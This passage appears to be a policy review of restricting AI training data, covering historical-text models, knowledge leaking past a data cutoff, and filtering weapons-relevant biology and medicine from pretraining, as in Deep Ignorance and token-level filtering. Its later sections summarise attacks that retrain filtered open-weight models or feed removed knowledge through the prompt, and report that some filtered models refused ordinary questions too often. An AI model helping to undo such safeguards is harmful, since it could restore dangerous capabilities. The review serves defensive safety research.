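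Cleaning can also change what a corpus covers. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes the building of a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from scanned periodicals. One cleaning step deleted lines in which too few of the words were alphabetic. In the scanned documents that Kocur checked, it removed 9.9 percent of the lines but 52 percent of the digits, because tables and price lists look like bad scans. A model trained on the cleaned corpus might therefore be poor at arithmetic, even though the original periodicals were full of numbers. Newer AI systems transcribe more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts into old documents.

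The talkie comparison probably exaggerates how much breadth matters, because the old text is dirtier as well as from a narrower period. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans and a different mix of subjects both contributed to the lower scores. A better experiment would compare hand-transcribed old text with an equal amount of equally clean web text.

Limiting training data to old text does not keep the corpus small either. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, and they expect this to be enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Their forecast suggests that even a severe restriction on the period the text comes from may leave enough to train a fairly capable general model.

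### Knowledge that gets past the cutoff

A limit on breadth works only if the excluded material stays out. Models trained on old text are a useful test because later knowledge is easy to recognise in their output. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with a classifier to detect phrases from after 1930. When they asked their model who was president of the United States in 1936, its answer still named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

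Luo and colleagues measured such leaks more systematically. They collected events from 1700 to 2025, asked each model to explain what happened and when, and had another AI model grade the answers. Under a lenient standard that did not require the right year, the conversational version of talkie-1930 correctly explained 53.3 percent of the events from before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of those from after it, or about 9 out of 1,025. One conversational version of TypewriterLM correctly explained 20.3 percent of the earlier events and 0.6 percent of the later ones. When the right year was also required, talkie-1930 got no later events right and this version of TypewriterLM got about one.

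Those rates are low, but low rates are hard to interpret for weak models. TimeCapsuleLLM, a smaller model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, showed no leaks. It also knew almost nothing about the events before its cutoff, so its result doesn't show that its corpus was clean. The test could also miss leaks that don't involve famous events, such as modern social attitudes.

Luo and colleagues traced leaked information in TypewriterLM about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to journal dates in the Harvard catalogue. The catalogue sometimes dates a journal by the year of its first issue, so a journal founded in 1890 could bring in volumes from the 1960s.

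Kocur had similar trouble with dates. He checked 3,978 documents against the records of the Internet Archive, the online library that held them, and found 13 scans from its lending collections, which contain modern books still in copyright. The date field had flagged none of them. Searching for modern words and dates also raised false alarms. "Stalin" was a surname in the press in 1914, and one encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the scanner had misread 1289. After all his checks, between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the corpus, or roughly 3 million to 26 million tokens, was still later text from his other main source, a library of transcribed literature. Most of it consists of translations and late works by older authors, so it may do little harm here, but the same share of laboratory manuals could do more damage.

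Material can also get in during post-training. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to grade talkie-1930's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to the period. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues were much stricter. Each answer in their post-training data could contain only words from a particular historical passage, plus a short list of common function words. This made their model, TypewriterLM, somewhat weaker. In a comparison on 376 prompts, its better version won 46.5 percent of the time against GPT-1900, a model less than half its size that had trained on answers written freely by a modern model.

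### Learning one subject from another

Whole corpora differ in many ways, so controlled experiments can show more precisely how a model's ability depends on the variety of its data, though they usually use much simpler tasks.

In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained small models on tasks that each had a hidden formula for turning a list of numbers into a single number, with some random noise. The model saw a few examples and had to predict the next result. The researchers varied how many different formulas appeared in training while keeping the total amount of training the same.

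When trained on few formulas, the model treated every new problem as if it used one of them, and it failed on unfamiliar formulas. Once training included enough formulas, on the order of 10,000, it switched to a method that worked almost as well as possible on any formula, including new ones it had to learn from examples.

If language models behave similarly, a limit on breadth could have little effect until it crosses a threshold. Cutting the number of tasks from a million to 100,000 might make no difference, while a further cut to 1,000 might remove the ability to learn new ones. However, the experiment used tiny models that solved one type of mathematical problem, and the threshold shifted with the training settings, so drafters can't take a number from it to use for text.

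A model's knowledge of particular things seems to grow more gradually. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often some 4,000 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned images, then measured how well 34 models recognised or drew those concepts without further training. Performance rose with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold increase in examples brought the same improvement. A model trained on a million pictures of cats and a hundred of some rare bird will be much worse at recognising or drawing the bird, however varied the rest of its data is.

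This is evidence against using a single breadth score, because two corpora could have the same score while one contained a thousand times as many examples of what the regulator is worried about. It also means that a partial cut achieves little, since removing 90 percent of the examples sets the model back by only one tenfold increase in examples.

Other abilities benefit from data on apparently unrelated subjects. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters pretrained with and without computer code. Compared with text alone, the best use of code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 percent and general knowledge by up to 4.2 percent. These gains are relative, so a reasoning score of 50 would rise to about 54. Performance on code itself increased twelvefold. A rule that kept code out of a model's training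 data to make it worse at hacking would therefore also make it slightly worse at reasoning about other things.

Talkie-1930 allows the opposite experiment, which tests how well a model can program after reading only old prose. Levine and colleagues gave a series of old-text models a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, then asked them to write new programs, with 100 attempts at each problem. Models of the same design trained on web text, which includes code, did far better, although the old-text models slowly improved with scale. The old-text models' correct answers were all either one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best one, the model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

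A model without code in its corpus is therefore a very poor programmer when given only a few examples. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) greatly narrows the gap with the modern twin. In *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer who publishes as ricdomolm trained talkie-1930 on 100,000 records of AI agents repairing software, then tested it on 446 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair. Over five runs, the model fixed between 16 and 23 bugs, an average of 4.48 percent. In *talkie-web-coder*, ricdomolm gave the modern twin the same training, and it fixed 23, 23 and 31 bugs in three runs, an average of 5.75 percent. With so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

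This result is a serious problem for rules that limit breadth only in pretraining. A model pretrained on almost no data about computers learned to repair software about as well as one pretrained on web data, once it had enough specialised examples. Both did poorly, though, and stronger models might differ more.

### Small models with narrow data

Specialised models often beat much larger general ones at their own task, which more directly challenges the claim that narrow data makes a model weak. Gupta and colleagues cite the image-outlining comparison described earlier, in which the smaller, specialised model won. However, they took the scores from separate papers, so the two models were not trained under the same conditions. The smaller model, UniLSeg, was also designed to work on many kinds of object and description, so its training images may not have been narrow in subject.

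Better evidence comes from models trained on narrow text from the start. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, trained models on short synthetic stories that used only words a small child would know. Models with under 10 million parameters wrote fluent stories several paragraphs long, which much larger models trained on general text often failed to do. Similarly, Kocur's models trained on old Polish, the largest with 349 million parameters, predicted unseen scanned text from the period better than two modern Polish models, one of them far larger. Part of that advantage probably comes from learning old spellings and typical scanning errors, skills that few people would consider dangerous.

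A possible explanation from Gupta and colleagues is that a model first needs enough parameters to produce fluent output, such as grammatical English, and after that its accuracy depends more on having the right data than on being bigger. This hypothesis fits the TinyStories result, since simple stories need little capacity for fluency. If it is right, a narrow corpus can help a small model by leaving it with less to learn.

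In programming, narrow fine-tuning can bring a small, broadly pretrained model up to the level of much larger general models. In *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025) trained small general-purpose models on records of a larger model fixing software. The version with 4 billion parameters solved 26.8 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 4.0 percent for Qwen 3 4B Instruct, a general model of the same size, and 26.0 percent for gpt-oss-120b, a general model with roughly 30 times as many parameters. *SWE-Spot* (2026) specialises each model further, in the code of a single software project. On several programming tasks, these 4-billion-parameter models beat open models up to eight times their size.

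Olmedo's small model also did far better than talkie-1930 and talkie-web after similar training, even though both have over three times as many parameters. The test sets and training records were not identical, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the size of the difference suggests that what a model learns in pretraining strongly affects how much it gains from specialised data. The Qwen 3 models had far more data of every kind, and the weak result of talkie-web, which trained on modern web pages, suggests that a wide range of text is not enough by itself.

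For a regulator, the subject of a narrow corpus matters more than how narrow it is. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model with trillions of parameters might never be able to reason about chemical weapons if it were trained only on Shakespeare. A model trained only on papers about toxic chemistry would be much more worrying, though its data would be just as narrow by any of the scores above. A rule that limits breadth to prevent a particular danger therefore has to specify which subjects the data may cover. A cap on diversity scores would allow both models, and might forbid a harmless one trained on a little of everything.

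## Removing one subject from the data

There is stronger evidence for filtering one subject, called the target subject, out of the training data than for limiting the data's volume or breadth, because researchers have trained nearly identical models with and without the removed material and compared them.

*Deep Ignorance*, the most detailed of these studies, tested whether filtering training data could keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. Researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI laboratory), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens that included many more academic papers and questions with answers.

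### Building the filter

The developer first has to define the subject to remove. The *Deep Ignorance* team took its definition from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on topics close to biological weapons. Experts wrote the questions to be harmless in themselves, so the test measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. Using an existing test meant the team didn't have to decide where the subject ends, but a regulator would have to. Rathi and Radford (2026) set their own boundary in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and defined it to include virology and human physiology but not psychiatry or public health.

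The next step is to collect labelled examples. WMDP-Bio supplies 24,453 research papers on the target subject and 66,360 on general biology. A filter trained only on research papers might miss the same facts in a lecture or a news story, so *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. A larger model labelled about 75,000 web pages. With papers on other subjects added, the filter's training set came to about 198,000 documents.

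Running even a small AI model over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of compute, so the filter starts with a keyword search. A language model extracted specialist terms from 15,231 of the target papers, then checked each term again for relevance. The final list had 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92 percent of the pretraining corpus, passed without further checks.

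A classifier then estimates the probability that each flagged document is about the target subject, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. *Deep Ignorance* set its main threshold at 0.0105, so its filter removed even documents with only about a 1 percent estimated chance of being about the subject.

Finally, the developer trains a model from scratch on the remaining data and tests it on the target subject and on everything else. The developer also trains a comparison model on the unfiltered data to measure the filter's effect.

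The team also tried skipping the classifier and removing every document that the keyword list flagged. This was the strictest filter, and it removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents.

The most compute-intensive version of filtering, which applied the classifier to all the data, used 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83 percent of the compute used to train the model. About half of that went into generating synthetic examples. The percentage should fall for larger models, because the compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed for training also grows with the size of the model.

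### Precision, recall and the threshold

A filter can miss documents on the target subject or remove unrelated ones. Recall is the share of documents on the target subject that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are on the target subject.

The *Deep Ignorance* team tested its keyword list on about 30,300 labelled documents, of which about 10,800 were on the target subject. From the published percentages, the list flagged about 24,100 documents. These included about 10,600 of the target documents, a recall of 98 percent. The other 13,500 were harmless, so precision was only 44 percent. Researchers often combine the two in a single score called F1:

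F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the keyword list, F1 is 0.61. A perfect filter would score 1.

The precision is low because the list contains ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies". An article about software for transplant clinics could easily contain both.

On a real corpus, precision is probably much worse than 44 percent, because target documents are far rarer there than in the test. The keyword list alone removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, while the list and classifier together, with the threshold raised to 0.5, removed 0.94 percent. If that 0.94 percent was exactly the set of target documents, the keyword list alone removed about eight harmless documents for every target document.

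A filter with high recall can also miss many documents. On the same assumption, the list caught about 3.9 million target documents in a corpus of 410 million, and at 98 percent recall it would have missed roughly 70,000 more. Even a small amount of leftover text can matter. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

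Lowering the threshold raises recall but lowers precision. For a dangerous subject, a regulator will usually care more about recall, because a missed document could teach the model something dangerous, while a wrongly removed one may have close substitutes elsewhere in the corpus. A rule that requires only a certain F1 score would treat the two errors as equally bad. A better rule would set a minimum recall and leave precision to the developer, which already has a commercial reason to improve it.

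### What the filtered models knew

A model can score 46 percent on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, while random guessing would score about 25. *Deep Ignorance* therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. It also used a second version, called a cloze test, in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the other options.

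| Filter | Target subject, multiple choice | Target subject, cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keyword list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keyword list only, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

All three filters lowered the model's score on the cloze test to about chance, but the filtered models still scored about ten points above chance on the multiple-choice test. They may have kept some knowledge of the subject or been good at spotting plausible answers.

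Filtered models might also have scored badly because the filter had removed practice questions along with the facts. To check this, the team trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 more multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both improved by about two points on the target subject, so the gap between them stayed the same. The filtered model therefore probably scored low because it lacked knowledge of the subject.

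Filtering did no clear damage to the general scores, though they vary too much to rule out a small effect. On one of the four tests, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, the score rose from 47 to 54 under one filter. Removing papers about viruses is unlikely to make a model better at reading stories, so a difference of a point or two on any of these tests could be chance.

### Training the knowledge back in

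Filtering is especially attractive for models with openly available weights. Anyone can download such a model and train it further. The safeguards developers add after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps of this training. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it from scratch.

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtered models could relearn the removed subject by training them on papers about it, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning it for more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing post-training methods. Those methods were versions of circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of text on the target subject. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

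Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.06 percent of the text the model was originally trained on, and the attack took 17 hours on two chips. The researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run a short attack could easily run a longer one. They expect the main obstacle to be the training material, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But the papers came from PubMed, a public database of medical research. Much of the cost therefore probably lies in knowing which papers to choose, which an attacker with some training in biology may already know.

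Rathi and Radford got a less encouraging result for filters that remove whole documents. They measured how much medical text a filtered model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one, and compared this with the amount needed after RMU, a method for making a finished model forget a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents needed only about 1.5 times as much text to catch up as one treated with RMU. Removing individual medical tokens raised the factor to 13. The two studies used different subjects, tests and comparison methods, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a drafter shouldn't assume that every filter makes a model ten times harder to retrain.

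*Deep Ignorance* also tested adding documents full of false statements about the target subject, in the hope that a misinformed model would be harder to retrain than an ignorant one. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the model's score on the subject. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

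The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information that a user gives it. A student who never took chemistry can answer a chemistry question with the right textbook page open, and a filtered model can do much the same.

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the summaries of target papers, then asked each question once on its own and once with the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking made models worse at using it, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted the widest range of attacks. But none of the protected models withstood an attacker who trained the model on the subject and then also put the relevant text in the prompt.

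This matters more now that many AI products can search the web, because a model may look up a fact it lacks. Someone might therefore object that a developer needs another safeguard to control what the model does with search results, and that this safeguard would make the filter unnecessary.

The objection is weaker for open-weight models, because their developer can't monitor how people use them and anyone can remove the safeguards added after pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* also points out that if dangerous information is easy to find, the user could have searched for it without a model. This is only a partial answer, since a model that reads ten papers and explains how they fit together gives the user more than a search engine would. For models that run on the developer's own servers, Rathi and Radford argue that filtering makes monitoring easier, because a model that has to work through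 an unfamiliar subject will write out more of its reasoning, which gives the monitor more chances to notice what the user is trying to do.

The same limit can be useful for legitimate work. A company could release a filtered model to everyone and give registered biologists access to a database of the removed papers. It could also train a separate version for them on the removed material.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

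If an article about hydroponic lettuce mentions food poisoning in one sentence, a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard all of it. Rathi and Radford tried to remove only the sentence.

One corpus of educational web pages shows why removing individual tokens instead of whole documents might help. About 77 percent of the pages contained at least one medical token. A document classifier flagged 18 percent of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discarded a lot of nonmedical text and left medical phrases throughout the rest of the corpus.

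Labelling individual tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that researchers can describe in words. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that all of "insert the catheter" was labelled and not only "catheter". This method was too slow for a whole corpus, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier with 224 million parameters.

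They filtered the labelled tokens in two ways. With masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also takes them out of the input, replacing each one with a placeholder. Removal had the stronger effect but left gaps in the text.

They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. The token-filtered models were also correct far less often than the unfiltered one when writing answers to users' health questions. The paper gives the drop as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with removal answered that a cold involves a lack of heat, usually below 10 degrees Celsius.

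### Where the 7,000-fold figure comes from

Rathi and Radford's most striking claim is that removing medical tokens slowed their largest model's learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing medical documents. They start from the loss of unfiltered models on medical text, which falls with training compute C roughly as

L = k × C^(−α)

where k and α are constants. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute C_f has a loss of L_f on medical text. An unfiltered model would reach the same loss with compute

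C_b = (k / L_f)^(1/α)

The slowdown is C_f / C_b. A slowdown of 30 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute.

Rathi and Radford trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size. After document filtering, their model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million. After token removal, it did about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million.

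That is a large effect, but the factor of 7,000 makes it look larger than most other measures would. When α is small, a modest increase in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute. If α were 0.05, for example, a 30-fold slowdown would mean 19 percent higher loss, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean 56 percent higher loss. The factor of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the main series, because the smallest of those, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/890 as much compute as the largest.

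The figure describes learning from the filtered corpus, so it doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times the original compute to restore the missing knowledge. An attacker with a collection of medical papers could train on those directly. In that experiment, the attack was 13 times as long against data removal as against RMU.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which may be the more important result. If the effect weakened with size, results from small models would be of little use for predicting how well filtering works on the models that governments worry about most.

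### Wrong labels and late starts

The best token classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on about 11 percent of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective when the rate was low, but further errors made less difference once it was high.

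The researchers found that a developer can partly make up for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold for removing text. A strict filter removes nearly all the medical text and only some of the rest, and a large enough model can still learn other subjects from what remains. But the strictest filters, which removed up to half of all tokens, made models worse at everything.

Token classifiers also worked better with crude training labels. When Rathi and Radford gave each token the label of its whole document or sentence, the resulting filter was only slightly worse. This would help with subjects that lack detailed labels.

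Filtering also has to start early. In the smaller models, leaving the first 40 percent of training unfiltered made the filter about ten times less effective. A rule that applied only to the later stages of training would lose most of the benefit. A company that discovered a flaw in its filter halfway through a training run would have to either pay to restart or accept a weaker result.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

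A filter is most likely to harm the subjects closest to its target. Rathi and Radford's token filter, which targeted medicine, slightly lowered scores on biology questions but had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. Token filtering also did less damage to biology than document filtering when both had the same effect on medicine.

The apparent damage from removing a subject depends on which neighbouring subjects researchers test. *Deep Ignorance* used high-school and college questions to check whether its filter harmed ordinary biology. It left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the target. That makes sense for an experiment, but a hospital would want its model to know virology. A regulator should therefore ask for results on the legitimate subjects nearest the target, even if the developer considers some loss there unavoidable.

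What replaces the filtered documents also matters. In one version, *Deep Ignorance* replaced them with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. This model had the highest average score on the general tests. A rule could encourage such replacement, which costs the developer little.

Filtering can also change how a model responds to questions about the missing subject. Ideally it would decline to answer, but a model with no medical knowledge might fail to recognise a medical question. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents learned the distinction badly and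 refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that after token removal, the model mainly has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy.

### Filtering by AI companies

Most leading AI companies do some filtering for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, but the companies disclose little about it. *Deep Ignorance* found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or whether removing it worked. OpenAI also reported extensive attempts to retrain its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful purposes, but it didn't say how many examples or training steps it used, so outsiders can't compare the result with the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*.

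In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They compared six kinds of classifier, from a simple search for dangerous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the company's large models at the time, with written instructions on what to flag. For another, they trained a model on harmful documents and flagged any text that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did.

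Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on texts written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.94. They then had the small model screen the corpus and the large one check what it flagged. This combination didn't work at all on real data, and the models trained on its output scored slightly higher on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents. A regulator should therefore be wary of a high F1 score on model-written documents and ask for results from models trained on the filtered data.

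The small classifier alone worked better. It reduced the score on the weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics or natural science. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 percent reduction because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

On the same scale, the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 42 percent of the above-chance score on multiple-choice questions and all of it on the cloze test. The two studies used different questions and models, so their results are only roughly comparable. The unfiltered Anthropic model scored less than nine points above guessing, so that study provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that could answer most of the questions. Chen and colleagues left to future work the question of how much of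 the lost knowledge an attacker could recover through further training or prompting.

### From facts to skills

All of these studies filtered the data to remove knowledge, and most of their tests measure factual recall. WMDP-Bio doesn't test whether a model can plan an experiment or help someone whose experiment has failed. A low score is good evidence that the model lacks certain facts, but weaker evidence that it couldn't help someone who already knows them.

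Filtering also seems to work poorly against general behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to make models safer from the start of training, partly by filtering out harmful and toxic text. *Deep Ignorance* tested attacks on two of the resulting models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain for harmful purposes than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of harmful answers. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which don't depend on particular knowledge.

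Persuasion probably belongs with the tendencies. Advertisements, sermons, novels and arguments between strangers all contain it, so no list of terms would pick it out. None of these studies tried to remove it, and a filter strict enough to do so would probably also remove much of the ordinary conversation in the corpus.

Programming is somewhere in between. Computer code is easy to recognise, so a filter for it could have high precision and recall. But most governments would not want to remove all programming, since they are usually concerned about hacking, which combines ordinary programming with knowledge of specific weaknesses in software. A filter could remove descriptions of known weaknesses, and a model might then have to find them itself. A good enough programmer can do that, so the filter would probably help least with the most capable models. Talkie-1930 is another reason for caution,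 because it repaired software nearly as well as its modern twin after fine-tuning.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related problem in their method. Their classifier selects text about medicine, but the text that most improves a model's medical ability may not look medical. For example, a statistics textbook might help a model interpret a drug trial, and no medical filter would remove it. They suggest measuring how much each piece of text contributes to an ability and filtering on that basis, but they haven't tested this.

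These results also apply only to models that learn from text. A model that learns from genetic sequences would need a different filter. A developer could bring the excluded subject back by training on the output of an unfiltered model.

### Would it work on the largest models?

The models in these experiments are all far weaker than the most capable ones. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took almost 50 times as much compute to pretrain as each model in *Deep Ignorance*, and more than 2,500 times as much as Rathi and Radford's largest, by the usual formula for estimating compute. Even the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model was weak for its size, scoring 53 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open model only slightly larger, scored 72 percent.

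Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better on bigger models over the whole range they tested, but they warn that this trend could reverse. Larger models learn more from each example, so at some size a model might pick up a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter misses, or from a handful that it finds through a search tool. Larger filtered models also needed more text to retrain, but that text was a smaller share of their original training data.

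A very capable model could also work out some of the missing facts from the remaining data. The scientists who discovered those facts worked from the knowledge of their time, and a filtered corpus would still contain most of it. Working out a fact would take much more effort than remembering it, so filtering might still slow down a malicious user. None of the experiments tested models capable enough to show by how much.

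Labelling may also become harder for the most capable models. Rathi and Radford used labelling models far more capable than the ones they trained, and the *Deep Ignorance* team used one with 70 billion parameters to build a filter for models a tenth of that size. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. It could use its previous model, which may be good enough for subjects that experts have already described in detail. The labels would be least reliable for a new danger that few people understand, which is also the case where the company would most need the filter.

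## Withholding biological data from biology models

Some AI models learn biology from DNA and protein sequences instead of text. A scientist might use one to predict whether a mutation causes disease, or to design a new enzyme. Similar abilities could help someone make a virus more dangerous, so some developers have left data on certain viruses out of training, and researchers have proposed controls on who can get such data.

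### Models that learn from sequences

DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, and a protein is a chain of about 20 kinds of amino acid. A model can treat each nucleotide or amino acid as a token and learn to predict it from the ones around it. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, many of these models use the transformer, the same design as GPT and Gemini.

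Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, and the chip company NVIDIA. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that its training data contained 9.3 trillion nucleotides from over 128,000 genomes, which is more tokens than the Olmo team used for Olmo 3. ESM3 is a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, the developers trained it to fill in hidden parts of each protein's sequence, shape and function. A scientist can then specify part of a protein and have the model propose the rest.

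A developer can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biology models can't assess a user's intent or refuse, so most of the safety has to come from controls on access, training data and weights. Arc released Evo 2's weights openly, which leaves the choice of training data as the main safeguard.

### A few large databases

Text about biology is scattered across the web, but most public sequence data sits in a small number of databases. Epoch AI counted 3.4 billion entries in the main DNA collection, which centres in the US, Europe and Japan run jointly. The Protein Data Bank, which holds experimentally measured protein structures, had only 213,000 entries and was growing by 6.5 percent a year, because each structure takes slow laboratory work. The US government owns, helps fund or otherwise supports many of the largest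 databases, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The government could therefore set conditions on access to them without regulating AI developers.

Control over these databases is less centralised than their small number suggests. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes federal biological data as fragmented and ungoverned, and proposes replacing agencies' current separate agreements with one tiered system.

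Sequences are also easier to sort than web pages, because a database entry usually names the organism the sequence came from. About 2 percent of the 252 million entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, come from viruses. A developer can remove those roughly 5 million entries by their labels, without a classifier. The exception is metagenomic data, which researchers get by sequencing everything in a sample, such as soil or seawater. Epoch AI notes that metagenomic databases often lack detailed information on where a protein came from, so a filter that relies on labels could miss viruses in them.

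Scientists already work with controlled access to human genetic data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes two systems run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Researchers apply for data from dbGaP, a database of genetic studies, and a committee of federal employees decides whether to grant access. All of Us, a large health research programme, keeps its data on its own computing platform. To get access, a researcher must pass an exam and their institution must sign a contract. Whole genomes are in a more restricted tier than less sensitive data.

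All of Us doesn't let researchers take a model trained on its data off the platform. For that reason, the National Academies doubt that All of Us is a suitable example for AI training data, but they say it shows that an organisation can keep the data, the model and its users inside one controlled system.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

The Evo 2 team excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. It kept viruses that infect only bacteria, which might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a statement published a year after the launch, reports that the exclusion made the model worse at predicting the sequences of human viruses and at related tasks. When the developers tried to get the model to produce harmful viral proteins, the results were "effectively random".

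A specialised version of Evo 2 did much better with viruses that attack bacteria, which the team had kept in the training data. Of 285 designs, 16 worked in the laboratory. What the model can design therefore seems to depend heavily on which genomes it was trained on.

Arc's launch statement described the excluded material as pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, which would include disease-causing bacteria, but the later statement mentions only viruses. A regulator would therefore need the exact list of what the developer removed.

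For the small open version of ESM3, the developers removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does, according to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) note that leaving out viral proteins noticeably lowered ESM3's scores on virus-related tests, and they report later work showing that outsiders can partly undo Evo 2's data exclusion.

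Another weakness of voluntary exclusion is that each developer has to decide alone what is dangerous. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data poses a meaningful risk, so some developers make their best guess.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

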